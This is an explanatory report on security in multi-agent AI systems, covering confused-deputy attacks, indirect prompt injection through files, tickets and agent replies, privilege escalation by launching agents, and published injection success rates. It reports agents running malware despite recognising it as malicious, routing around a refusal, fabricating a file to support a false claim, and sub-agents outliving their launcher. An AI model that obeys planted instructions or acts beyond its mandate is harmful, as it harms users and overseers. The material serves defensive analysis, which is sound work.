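A sensible precaution is to keep dangerous tools away from any agent that reads outside material. This limits what that agent can do directly, but it must then ask another agent whenever its task needs one of those tools. The precaution can therefore increase the number of requests that reach the agent with the tools and may have originated in the outside material.

### Interfaces and handoffs

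In traditional software, a developer decides in advance how one program may ask another for something, but in a multi-agent system, a model may make most of those decisions while the system is running.

| | Interface written by a developer | Handoff written by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Set by the code | Chosen by a model from the agents available |
| Content | Values in fields that the developer defined | Text composed for the occasion |
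| Timing | At points in the program that a reviewer can find | Whenever the model's output calls for help |
| What a reviewer can read beforehand | The form of every request | The instructions and tools from which the model will produce requests |

Current products work in the second way. In OpenAI's multi-agent service for developers, a root agent can create a tree of sub-agents, and the agents coordinate by creating other agents, sending messages and waiting for replies. In one of OpenAI's code examples, the developer names a model and gives it a plain-language instruction to delegate. A reviewer can read that instruction in advance but not the requests that result from it, because the model writes them only when it runs.

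Developers can move a system back towards the first column by fixing the order in which agents act or by requiring handoffs to use set fields. Each of these constraints leaves the agents less free to respond to something unexpected.

*SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on agent security, describes this as a move away from code paths that people write by hand and can verify before a program runs. But systems still typically check an agent's identity once, give it a fixed set of permissions, and assume that it will keep to its expected business logic. In the survey's example, an agent with permission to read email might use that permission to summarise meeting notes or to extract password reset links, depending on what it has read.

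They also try to prove that no one can verify agents in advance. They imagine an agent that simulates an arbitrary computer program and takes a forbidden action only if that program eventually stops. A verifier that could always tell whether such an agent was safe could also tell whether any program stops, and computer scientists have known since the 1930s that no general method can do this.

The proof supports their conclusion less than it appears to. It applies equally to traditional software, but engineers still verify particular programs. It also concerns predicting what an agent will attempt, and a system can refuse a forbidden action when the agent attempts it without having predicted the attempt. The practical difference between the two kinds of software is more modest. Tymshare's engineers could have found the line of code that opened the output file, but no single line of code produces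 a model's decision to contact the finance agent.

### How many routes a request can take

Each of n agents can send requests to n − 1 others, so there are n(n − 1) possible pairs of sender and recipient. Requests from A to B count separately from requests from B to A because the two agents may have different permissions. Five agents have 5 × 4 = 20 possible pairs and twenty agents have 20 × 19 = 380, so increasing the number of agents from five to twenty gives someone 19 times as many pairs to consider.

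Real systems use fewer links between agents, partly because messages take time and computing power, and partly because some agent has to keep track of the whole task. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) describes two common layouts. In a round robin, the agents act in a set order and each passes work to the next. In a hub-and-spoke layout, an orchestrator decides which agent acts next, and the others communicate through it.

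| Layout | Direct pairs | 5 agents | 20 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent can contact every other | n(n − 1) | 20 | 380 |
| Hub and spoke | 2(n − 1) | 8 | 38 |
| Round robin | n | 5 | 20 |

A hub-and-spoke system has fewer direct routes, but text can still pass between agents through the hub. In a system of 20 agents, 19 surround the orchestrator. What one of them reports can affect what the orchestrator tells any of the other 18, which gives 19 × 18 = 342 indirect routes. Adding the 38 direct routes brings the total to 380, the same as if every agent were directly connected to every other. The hub-and-spoke layout does give engineers a single place to inspect messages, which a system with 380 direct connections lacks.

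Agents can also influence each other through shared files. Reid and colleagues describe an incident in the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a digital workspace. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 referred to a contact list of 93 people that did not exist. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look it up, Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. Other agents that found the file treated it as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days searching for the list while people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

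That incident involved no attacker, but hostile text can travel by the same route. *Control the Chain, Secure the System* (Kolhe, 2026) recounts an attack that the security researcher Johann Rehberger described in September 2025. Two coding assistants, Copilot and Claude, work on the same files. Hostile text leads Copilot to change Claude's configuration, and the next time someone uses Claude, it runs the attacker's code. Claude could then change Copilot's configuration in return. The attack would not appear in a record of messages between the two agents, because neither sent the other a request.

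### False reports from sub-agents

Triedman and colleagues tested whether hostile content could make a multi-agent system run harmful code when the user had asked for something innocent. They used three open-source frameworks for building such systems, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, and changed the default settings as little as possible. The attacker controlled only a file or web page that the system would read. In the simplest version:

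1. The orchestrator asks a file-reading agent to open a file.
2. The file contains a false error report, according to which the system must run the file in order to read it.
3. The file-reading agent returns this text to the orchestrator as though it were an account of its own work.
4. The orchestrator asks an agent that can run code to run the file.

A hostile web page led the systems to run harmful code 45–64% of the time, averaged across models. Some combinations of model and orchestrator did so every time. Earlier kinds of prompt injection almost never had this effect on the same systems.

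Triedman and colleagues explain the difference by distinguishing the content an agent produces from metadata, such as error messages and progress reports, which the orchestrator uses to decide what to do next. An orchestrator has to respond to error reports to recover from real errors. The attack exploits this by making the attacker's request look like a report from a trusted sub-agent. Triedman and colleagues call the sub-agents confused deputies, but by Gallo's definition the agent that runs the code is the clearer example, because it holds the privilege that the attacker lacks.

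The attack could succeed even when an agent refused to take part. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code. The file-reading agent then wrote a harmful program itself, with a comment warning against running it, and a third agent ran it. If an orchestrator treats a refusal as just another failed step to work around, one cautious agent is not enough to protect the system.

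The percentages apply to a limited set of systems, because Triedman and colleagues chose frameworks that needed little configuration and excluded many that businesses customise heavily. This kind of attack also needs an agent that can run code, and a company can leave such an agent out.

### The same command from a user, a document and another agent

In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested whether 18 models, including versions of GPT-4, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, respond differently to a harmful command depending on how it arrives. The command was to install malware on the computer running the agent, and it arrived in one of three ways: in a user's message, in hidden text in a document the agent retrieved, or in a request from another agent that had retrieved such a document.

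| Route | Models that ran the command at least once |
|---|---|
| User's message | 17 of 18 (94.4%) |
| Retrieved document | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
| Another agent | 18 of 18 (100%) |

The rows differ because of three models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 resisted the command in a document, and Llama 4 resisted it in both a document and a user's message. All three ran the command when another agent asked them to. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy and apply weaker safeguards to their requests.

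The results support a weaker conclusion. Lupinacci and colleagues tried six versions of the prompt up to three times each, and counted a model as vulnerable if it ran the malware in any trial. A model that complies 10% of the time would have about an 85% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁸) of complying at least once in 18 independent trials. The table therefore shows little about how often each model complied, and a model that complied once could have the same label as one that always did.

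Other things changed along with the sender. The original prompt combined the command with sentences meant to persuade the model to run it, but the first agent passed on only the command. The second agent's job was to carry out instructions from the first. It may have complied because of that job, or because the message no longer contained the manipulative language that had made other models more cautious. Lupinacci and colleagues argue that keeping each agent's internal structure the same isolated trust between agents as the cause, but the wording and the job still changed. A better comparison would have a human user send the bare command to an agent with the same job.

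Sub-agents are meant to carry out requests, and an orchestrator that summarises what it has read may drop suspicious wording while keeping the instruction. The sub-agent then receives a plain order that gives it less reason for suspicion than the original text would have. The sub-agent's readiness to comply and the loss of suspicious wording often occur together, so it may not matter much to someone defending a system which of them led the sub-agent to follow the instruction.

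In the tests where the command came in a user's message, five models ran it even though they had identified it as malicious in their reasoning. Lupinacci and colleagues call the assumption "capability implies permission", because the models acted as if having a tool entitled them to use it. As in other confused deputy cases, this check fails because it tests the model's own authority and not the requester's.

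Agents also defer to each other when nobody is attacking them. Reid and colleagues cite Barrak's study of a system in which one agent planned a task, another carried it out and a third criticised the result. A flawed initial plan was the best predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

Both attack experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, which their developers have since replaced. The percentages from these experiments are not estimates of how often a model released in late 2026 would comply.

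### ServiceNow's agents and a hidden share purchase

In 2025, the security company AppOmni found that agents in Now Assist, part of ServiceNow's software for managing work such as IT support, could recruit other agents to carry out an attacker's request. When a Now Assist agent cannot complete a task, a component called the Orchestrator looks for another that can, among agents in the same team that are marked as discoverable. Agents published to the same channel join one team and become discoverable by default, often without users realising it.

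Aaron Costello, a researcher at AppOmni, tested two of ServiceNow's standard agents. One categorised support tickets, and the other could read and change records. He created a user who could submit tickets but could not read anyone else's. This user submitted a ticket containing an instruction to copy the contents of a confidential ticket into the new one, with the help of other agents if necessary. When an administrator asked the first agent to work on the new ticket, the second agent copied the confidential text into it, where the user could read it. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

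AppOmni describes this as a harmless agent recruiting more powerful ones, which were more powerful because of their tools. By default, Now Assist agents run with the permissions of the user who started the interaction, here the administrator. An own-authority check and a user-authority check would both have passed, since the administrator could read and change both tickets. Only a mandate check would have failed, because she had asked for work on one ticket and had not asked the system to copy another. In further tests, Costello used similar instructions to give a malicious user the administrator role and to send data out by email.

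ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended, and updated its documentation. Costello agreed, telling The Hacker News (2025) that the discovery "isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior" under certain default settings. That is accurate, but customers still have to work out how their agents might combine. Publishing the record-changing agent changed what a hostile ticket could do through the categorising agent, which nobody had edited. Tymshare's engineers made a similar change when they granted the compiler its licence.

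AppOmni recommends putting agents into small teams, each limited to a particular task, so that an agent that reads tickets cannot reach one that changes unrelated records. Customers then lose some of the flexibility that discovery was meant to provide. AppOmni also recommends having a person approve each action by tools that change records or send email. It sells software for monitoring agents, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but ServiceNow's response confirms that the agents were behaving as designed.

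In the ServiceNow test, a weaker agent passed the request to a stronger one as a new task. A request can also come back inside an answer. Kolhe describes a November 2025 demonstration by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, which called the technique agent session smuggling. A financial assistant asked a malicious research agent for market news, and the reply contained hidden instructions as well as the news. The assistant followed the instructions and bought ten shares, while the user saw only the news summary.

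In Kolhe's account, the financial assistant bought the shares with a tool it was allowed to use. He presents this partly as a failure to limit what the research agent could do, and suggests that narrower permissions would have made that agent's attempt to buy shares fail. But removing all of the research agent's permissions would not have prevented the purchase, as long as it could still send a reply.

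Unit 42 assumed in its demonstration that the research agent was already hostile, so the demonstration does not show how an attacker would take control of one. That assumption is most realistic when another company runs the agent. A rule against unsolicited requests would not have stopped the purchase, because the instructions arrived in a reply that the financial assistant had asked for.

### Launching an agent that has the permission

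ServiceNow's agents could recruit only agents that someone had already deployed. Some systems also let agents create new ones. Reid and colleagues describe a variant of the confused deputy problem in which an agent that lacks a permission configures and launches another agent that has it, then delegates the action requiring that permission to the new agent.

In the invoice system from the previous section, suppose an email-reading agent cannot make payments but can launch other agents from a list of company-approved types. One of these is a finance agent with a $50,000 limit. After reading a hostile email, the email reader launches a finance agent and tells it to pay. The payment passes an own-authority check because the finance agent is allowed to make it. An engineer reviewing the email reader's permissions would see a right to launch agents but no right to make payments.

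The effect depends on where a new agent gets its permissions. In OpenAI's multi-agent service, sub-agents share the tools available to the original request, so launching one adds no new tools. If new agents take the user's permissions, as ServiceNow's do by default, they cannot do anything the user isn't allowed to do, but they may have tools that the launching agent lacks. The risk is greatest when permissions depend on the type of agent, regardless of who launches it, because the email reader can then obtain a permission that neither it nor the user has.

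In that last arrangement, the right to launch an agent is worth as much as everything the new agent may do. Let P(A) be the privileges that agent A holds directly, and L(A) the types of agent that it may launch. If nothing else checks the launch or the later request, A's effective authority E(A) is:

E(A) = P(A) ∪ E(B₁) ∪ E(B₂) ∪ …

where B₁, B₂ and so on are the types in L(A). Each of these may be able to launch others, so the calculation has to follow the whole chain. An engineer who reviews only P(A) can greatly underestimate what A can cause. The same calculation applies to existing agents that carry out A's requests without question.

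Launching an agent also gives the requester more influence than contacting an existing one. An established finance agent has its developer's instructions about which payments are normal, but a new agent may have little to go on except what the launching agent wrote. Adding an agent to a system of n also creates 2n more possible pairs of requester and recipient, so a twenty-first agent adds 40. Reid and colleagues warn that a sub-agent may keep running after the system stops the agent that launched it. Shutting down a deceived agent therefore does not always stop the action it delegated.

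### What developers tell models about authority

Reid and colleagues attribute the problem partly to training, writing that models are "generally not trained to question the user's authority." If so, an agent that receives a handoff will tend to assume that the sender had the authority to write it. They do not test this claim, but the rules that two leading developers publish for their models provide a partial check.

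OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company intends its models to behave, sets out a chain of command for deciding which instructions apply in a given situation. Instructions from OpenAI rank highest, followed by those from developers and then users, while messages from tools have no authority. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an update to the spec that August, but the main changes they list concern other matters, such as conversations with teenagers and false premises.

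Anthropic's counterpart is a long statement of the values and behaviour the company wants from Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes its own role in training as crucial. A summary by Anthropic lists three kinds of principal whose wishes Claude has to balance: Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and end users.

The claim is too strong if taken broadly. Both companies intend their models to consider who gave an instruction, and under OpenAI's ranking, a command in a web page should have no authority when a tool returns the page.

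The claim is easier to defend if it concerns whether someone is entitled to a particular action. A ranking determines which instruction prevails when two conflict, but not whether a user may spend $4,800. In discussing harmful instructions, the *Model Spec* tells models to obey users and developers except in specific categories that call for refusal or a safer response. A routine payment would not normally fall into such a category, whoever asked for it. Consistent with this, the models that resisted in Lupinacci and colleagues' tests did so because they identified the command as malicious, and a request to pay an invoice contains no comparable sign of malice.

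The ranking also depends on where the surrounding software places a message. A sub-agent's report may reach the orchestrator as tool output, which has no authority. The orchestrator's next handoff may reach another agent in the slot for user messages, which gives it a user's authority. If the orchestrator copies a sentence from the report into the handoff, that sentence gains authority, even if it came from a hostile web page. Both models could follow the chain of command exactly and still carry out the attacker's request.

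A rule against trusting other agents would not solve this, because a sub-agent that refused every request from its orchestrator would be useless. The sub-agent would have to tell which requests the orchestrator was entitled to make, and current models may be poorly prepared for that. Reid and colleagues point out that developers train most models on conversations with a single user, so the models get little practice in tracking what different people may see or do. They cite work by Mireshghallah and colleagues in which models summarising meetings disclosed private information about 40% of the time, even when explicitly told to protect it.

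## Why is an instruction in ordinary language hard to verify?

A finance agent that receives a payment request could try to establish four things before acting:

1. who sent the message;
2. whether anyone altered it on the way;
3. what it asks for;
4. whether the party behind the request was entitled to ask.

Engineers can reliably identify a message's sender and detect alterations, usually with a digital signature. The sender uses a secret private key to calculate a value, the signature, from the exact text of the message. Anyone with the matching public key can test whether the signature fits the text, and the test fails if a single character has changed. A valid signature therefore shows that someone with the private key signed exactly these words.

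A signature does not show what the words mean or whether the signer had the right to make the request. In the invoice example, an outsider's email led the orchestrator to request a $4,800 payment. The orchestrator's signature on that request would be valid, because the orchestrator sent it and nobody altered it.

More elaborate records have the same limit. In *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) favour recording agents' identities, permissions and interactions on blockchains, which are shared records designed to make any change detectable. But they acknowledge that a blockchain cannot determine whether information is true or whether a tool call is safe.

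### One request in two forms

Suppose the orchestrator has to request payment of a genuine invoice from a supplier called Northgate. It could send a typed function call:

`pay_invoice(supplier=2041, invoice=817, amount=4800.00, currency="USD", approval=5530)`

Or it could send two sentences: "Please settle Northgate's latest invoice today, about $4,800. Finance has approved this."

| | What a program can check in the function call | What a program can check in the sentences |
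|---|---|---|
| Operation | Whether the name is on a fixed list | Nothing, until a model interprets "settle" |
| Supplier | Whether supplier 2041 exists | Whether any supplier's name contains "Northgate", though several may |
| Invoice | Whether invoice 817 exists, is unpaid and came from this supplier | Nothing, until a model decides which invoice is the latest |
| Amount | Whether it matches the invoice and is within the limit | Whether the figure is within the limit, but "about" leaves the exact sum open |
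| Approval | Whether record 5530 exists and covers this invoice | Nothing |
| Completeness | Whether any field is empty | Nothing, because a sentence has no required fields |

A model can convert an instruction into a function call for a program to check, but the program then checks only the model's interpretation of the instruction. If two suppliers are called Northgate and the model picks the wrong one, the call may still pass every check.

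The approval number is useful because it refers to a record that is outside the message and that only certain people can create. If the engineer had instead included the field `approved=true`, the function call would be no better evidence than the sentence. Typed arguments make a claim easier to find, but someone still has to compare it with a source that the requester does not control.

Anyone who can get text in front of the agent can write "Finance has approved this", and the sentence looks the same whether it is true or false. A model can judge whether the claim is plausible from the tone of the message, the size of the payment and what usually happens in the company, but a forger can imitate all of these. An agent with access to the approval records could look the invoice up, but then it would be relying on the records rather than the sentence.

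### What a signature covers after a paraphrase

Suppose the user writes and signs, "Pay Northgate's invoice 817 if it matches the purchase order." The orchestrator then tells the finance agent, "Pay Northgate's invoice 817." The user's signature is not valid for the new sentence, because she signed different words.

The orchestrator could sign its own version, but that would prove only that the orchestrator wrote it. It could also attach the user's original message with her signature. The finance agent could then verify what she had asked for, but it would still have to determine whether the new request followed from the original. Here it does not, because the orchestrator dropped the condition about the purchase order. A program can compare two texts character by character, but it has no comparable way to decide whether one sentence fairly restates another. Developers would probably use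 another language model for that, which could also make mistakes.

Forwarding the user's exact words would avoid the problem only in simple cases, because an orchestrator's job is to divide a task into parts that the user never wrote down. If she asks it to prepare for a board meeting, her signed message may not mention the sales figures that a sub-agent has to fetch, so her signature can't show that she approved the request for them.

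Reid and colleagues suggest paraphrasing agents' messages in transit, because this can block many of the hidden codes that agents might use to evade oversight. But paraphrasing would also invalidate any signature on the original wording. A system could avoid this conflict by signing a set of fixed fields and paraphrasing only the text around them, provided the fields contain everything the recipient needs to act.

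### What a structured form can and cannot fix

Reid and colleagues call such fixed fields a structured handoff and illustrate the benefit with a travel-booking system. A contractor asks a company's general assistant to book a flight to Sydney for a conference and two nights in a nearby hotel. The assistant passes the request to a booking agent.

If the assistant writes an ordinary sentence, it reports the request accurately but omits the departure airport and cabin class. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, which is usually right and which nothing in the message contradicts. It therefore books a business-class flight from the wrong airport. If the assistant has to fill in a form instead, the fields for departure airport and cabin class are empty, so the booking agent stops and has the assistant ask the contractor for the missing details.

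The form prevents a common kind of failure. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which about a third of failures in multi-agent systems came from poor coordination between agents, such as an agent withholding information or not asking for clarification. A form also limits what a handoff can contain. A hidden instruction can't fit in a field that accepts only three-letter airport codes, though it can fit in a comments field.

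However, the empty fields help only if the assistant leaves them empty. Language models sometimes make up missing details. If the assistant had guessed the airport and the cabin class, the form would have been complete and the booking agent would have had no reason to stop.

A correctly completed form can also contain an unauthorised request. Suppose the contractor asks for business class and the assistant enters it, along with the right airport and dates. Every field is valid, but the form does not show whether a contractor may fly business class at the company's expense. A program could check the travel policy if it knew who was travelling. It would need to get the traveller's identity from the company's sign-in system, because a name entered by the assistant would be another unsupported claim.

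The same is true of the $4,800 payment. A form could require a supplier, an amount and an account number, and the outsider's email could contain all three. A structured format helps the recipient establish what is being requested and gives engineers a convenient place to check that the requester is entitled to it, but the format does not perform that check.

### One channel for instructions and data

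The assistant that fills in the travel form is a language model, so the values it enters can depend on anything it has read. Developers' instructions, users' messages and outside material all enter a model's context window, the text it can take into account at one time. Zhu and colleagues give this as a reason models may mistake untrusted data for instructions.

The surrounding software splits all this text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and joins them into one sequence. The model uses the whole sequence to calculate how likely each possible next token is. The software chooses one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. Developers insert markers to show where a user's message or a tool's result begins, and train models to give these markers weight. But the markers are tokens in the same sequence, and nothing in the model prevents the words of a web page from affecting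 which tool the model calls next.

Engineers cannot simply cut off that influence, because a model can summarise a page only if the page's words affect its output. They want the page to affect the summary without affecting the model's choice of actions, but the model produces both through the same calculation.

Because of this shared channel, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects no equivalent of the parameterised query for language models. In such a query, the developer writes a command with a gap in it, such as "find the applicant whose name is ___". If a visitor types a database command into the gap, the database searches for that text as a name instead of running it. A language model has no such gap because, in David C's words, "there is only ever 'next token'".

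He is particularly wary of partial defences that filter out known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Zhu and colleagues cite a proposal for structured queries, which would give models separate channels for instructions and data. This is closer to a parameterised query, but a model that uses both channels to produce its answer must still learn to ignore commands in the data.

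A full equivalent of parameterised queries for agents would also rule out some useful work. Parameterised queries work because the developer knows the structure of the command before the data arrives. An agent can sometimes plan its actions before it reads anything untrusted, which gives it some of the same protection. But a user who says "do what our accountant asks in her email" wants the email to determine the actions, so the agent can't plan them before reading it.

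David C regards models as "inherently confusable", so he advises designers to assume that injected text could let an attacker directly use any tool the model can call. He says a language model may not be suitable for a system where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

He recommends a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, the orchestrator would lose its right to request payments as soon as it read the outsider's email. But in a multi-agent system, the finance agent receives only the orchestrator's request, not the email. It would apply the orchestrator's privileges unless the software had recorded where the content came from.

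### How often current models follow planted instructions

David C explains why models can follow instructions hidden in data, but finding out how often they do requires testing. Developers publish some of their results in system cards, which describe the tests they ran on a new model. Security companies and researchers also run their own tests.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), a group that includes staff of AI developers and of the British and American governments' AI institutes, describe a public competition to attack AI agents. Over three weeks, 464 people attacked 13 models by hiding instructions in material that agents would read. An attack counted only if the agent took a harmful action and concealed it from the user. According to Gray Swan, the security company that ran the competition, 8,648 of more than 272,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3%. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude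 Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their developers have since replaced both models.

The differences between later models are much wider. The following figures are from Gray Swan's tests of indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker had up to 15 attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the July figures from Anthropic's system card. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the later ones from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

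| Model | When published | Attacker succeeded within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark | July 2026 | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 20.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Late 2026 | 2.3% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Late 2026 | 94.3% |

The two sets of results may not be directly comparable because Gray Swan has revised its benchmark, but the gap between the best and worst models is too large for the revision to explain. This gap matters in a multi-agent system because the agents may run on different models, and a company might choose a cheap or open model for the sub-agent that reads web pages.

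Results for a single model also vary with the setting. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards. VentureBeat also reports that an adaptive attacker succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, and in 2.09% with safeguards on. Both rates are well above the model's 0.5% for a single attempt on Gray Swan's benchmark.

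Developers also count successes in different ways. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6 Sol gave an average success rate of 3.77% for instructions hidden in emails, files and similar material. This is much lower than the 20.0% in the table, but that figure comes from a test that allows 15 attempts and uses different attacks. When Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 with new safeguards, it gave an attacker 100 attempts in each browser environment and reported that 1.4% of individual attacks succeeded. That rate does not show in how many environments the attacker ever succeeded.

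These tests mostly hide instructions in outside material, not in requests from other agents. In the older experiments by Lupinacci and colleagues, some models that had resisted instructions in a document obeyed another agent, which suggests that handoffs need to be measured separately.

### Does it matter if the failure rate is low?

One objection is that models are improving so quickly that the problem may soon be negligible. The best evidence comes from browser agents, which read a great deal of untrusted text. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the attacker's chance of success within 15 attempts fell by more than half between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) states that the company's latest models already score too well on common robustness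 tests for those tests to reveal further progress.

These are real gains, but an attacker can often try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Opus 5 failed on 0.2% of single attempts. At that rate, an attacker would have about an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and about an 86% chance in 1,000. Emails and web pages cost almost nothing to produce, so an attacker could easily make 1,000 attempts.

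This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, meaning that one attempt's failure does not change the next one's chance of success. Published results for repeated attempts provide a check. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the Opus 4.6 figures are for the graphical interface without safeguards.

| Model | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
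|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |

The formula overestimates the attacker's success every time. For Opus 4.5, the gap grows from about 5 percentage points at 10 attempts to about 36 at 100. One likely reason is that some situations are much easier to attack than others. If a model always fails in one situation out of 50 and never fails in the rest, an attacker in a randomly chosen situation has a 2% chance of success, whether they make one attempt or 1,000. Repeated attempts may also be too similar. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that a large collection of successful attacks may consist of the same attack repeated many times, and that training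 on more attacks left agents easier to hijack.

The 18% and 86% figures for Opus 5 are therefore probably too high for an attacker who keeps trying similar attacks in one place, but they could be too low for one who learns from each failure or looks for the most vulnerable situation. An attacker who finds an attack that works can also reuse it against other companies that run the same model.

Independence matters less for an attacker with many targets. If someone sends one hostile email to each of 10,000 companies and the 0.2% rate applies to all of them, the expected number of successes is 10,000 × 0.002 = 20, whether or not the attempts are independent. Dependence changes only how far the actual number is likely to be from 20.

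If the browser test's 129 scenarios were a random sample, seeing no successful attacks would be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. But attackers do not choose their pages at random, and they can design new ones after a model's release. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, has warned that attackers now use long passages resembling code, which models mistake for genuine instructions.

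A low failure rate still slows attacks and gives defenders more chances to notice them. David C advises companies to log failed tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works. Where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse, a rate of 0.2% may be good enough. The external ID that AWS uses gives a different kind of protection. A customer of Example Corp who tries to use another customer's role will fail on the thousandth attempt for the same reason as on the first, as long as Example Corp's software attaches the right ID.

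A model that never followed a planted instruction could still pay the wrong person. If a user tells the orchestrator to pay every invoice that finance has approved, an outsider can send an invoice marked "approved by finance". The orchestrator could treat the invoice purely as data, find that it meets the user's condition, and request the payment. It would have accepted a claim of approval from someone with no authority to approve anything. A test that counts planted instructions would not detect this mistake, because the invoice contains none.

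## Why can the deputy not judge a request by the reasoning behind it?

A finance agent usually does not receive the reasons behind another agent's request. If the wording cannot show whether the request is proper, the finance agent could ask for the reasons and judge the answer, as a human accountant does when a colleague asks for an odd payment. But the reasons the other agent gives may not be the real ones.

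### What reaches the receiving agent

Each agent normally has its own context window. When an orchestrator delegates a task, it describes the task and leaves out most of what it has read.

Suppose the user in the accounts department writes, "Pay the invoices due this week, and leave anything unusual for me." The orchestrator reads 40 emails. One contains Northgate's invoice 817 for $4,800, which lists a different bank account from last month's invoice. The orchestrator concludes that the change is routine and tells the finance agent, "Pay Northgate's invoice 817, $4,800, to the account on the invoice."

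| What the orchestrator had | What the finance agent receives |
|---|---|
| The user's request, including "leave anything unusual for me" | Nothing |
| 40 emails | One invoice number and an amount |
| The fact that the bank account had changed | Nothing |
| A judgement that the change was probably routine | "to the account on the invoice" |

The finance agent does not learn that there was a doubt, or that the user wanted to settle such doubts herself.

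The longer the chain of agents, the more of the reasoning behind a request is lost. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* notes that an agent can often catch a mistake within a session by checking its action logs. After enough summaries, however, only the conclusion remains, and the next agent takes it as given.

A restriction can also be passed on in words that no longer make it binding. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, tested this with invented office tasks, each with an unmet condition. In one example, an agent has to send a summary to a supplier, but the required security approval is missing. A reviewer with the full policy record identifies the problem, a model writes a handoff, and a separate executor chooses an action without seeing the full record. The handoff describes the approval as a formality to complete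 later, and the executor acknowledges that it is missing but sends the summary anyway.

Sun and colleagues kept only cases where the reviewer had found the problem, so later failures came from the handoff or the executor's response to it.

| Type of handoff | Restriction lost its force | Executor chose a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction passed on in full | 0% | 0% |
| Responsibility deferred | 76.7% | 60.8% |
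| Repeated compression | 97.2% | 31.9% |

The experiment shows that a correct judgement by one agent gives little protection if the next agent receives a weakened version of it. Its figures do not estimate how often real systems fail, because the handoff conditions were designed to put pressure on the restriction, and the executor was told to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to stop because of caveats alone.

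### One message with several possible histories

The orchestrator's message about invoice 817 could have arisen in very different ways:

- **Sound inference:** Northgate had confirmed its new bank account, and the orchestrator found the confirmation.
- **Honest error:** The orchestrator found a confirmation from another supplier and mistook it for Northgate's.
- **Planted instruction:** An outsider's email told the orchestrator that the user had already approved the change.

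The finance agent receives the same words each time, so no method of judging those words gives it a basis for treating the cases differently. The own-authority check fails for a similar reason.

Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, makes the limit precise. Let T mean that a request is tainted, in the sense that planted text caused it, and let m be the message:

P(T | m) = P(m | T) × P(T) / [P(m | T) × P(T) + P(m | not T) × P(not T)]

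Suppose 1 request in 200 is tainted, so P(T) = 0.005. If tainted requests read just like the others, P(m | T) equals P(m | not T). The two terms cancel, so after reading the message, the finance agent should still put the chance that the request is tainted at 0.5%. If it pays every request, it will be right 199 times out of 200 but will also make every tainted payment.

A more capable finance agent would be no better at judging a request from the message alone. Improving the orchestrator might reduce the share of tainted requests, because it might follow fewer planted instructions.

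The estimate changes only if the finance agent has a sign that is more common in one group than in the other. The percentages here are invented.

| Sign | Share of tainted requests with it | Share of other requests with it | Chance of taint when it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesslike wording | 90% | 90% | 0.5% |
| An outside email contributed to the request | 100% | 20% | 2.5% |
| The bank account is new | 60% | 1% | 23.2% |
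| The bank account is new and the supplier denies changing it | 50% | 0.01% | 96.2% |

Even if the deputy knew for certain that an outside email had contributed to a request, the chance that the request was tainted would be only 2.5%, because genuine invoices also arrive by email. The company's payment records and a call to the supplier are more informative. An attacker can imitate businesslike wording but cannot easily change what Northgate's staff say on the phone.

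So the finance agent can catch some bad requests if it has good records. But it can mostly use them only to check facts about the payment. If the user had asked only for a summary, and the agent received a request to pay a genuine invoice to the right account, the records would not show that anything was wrong.

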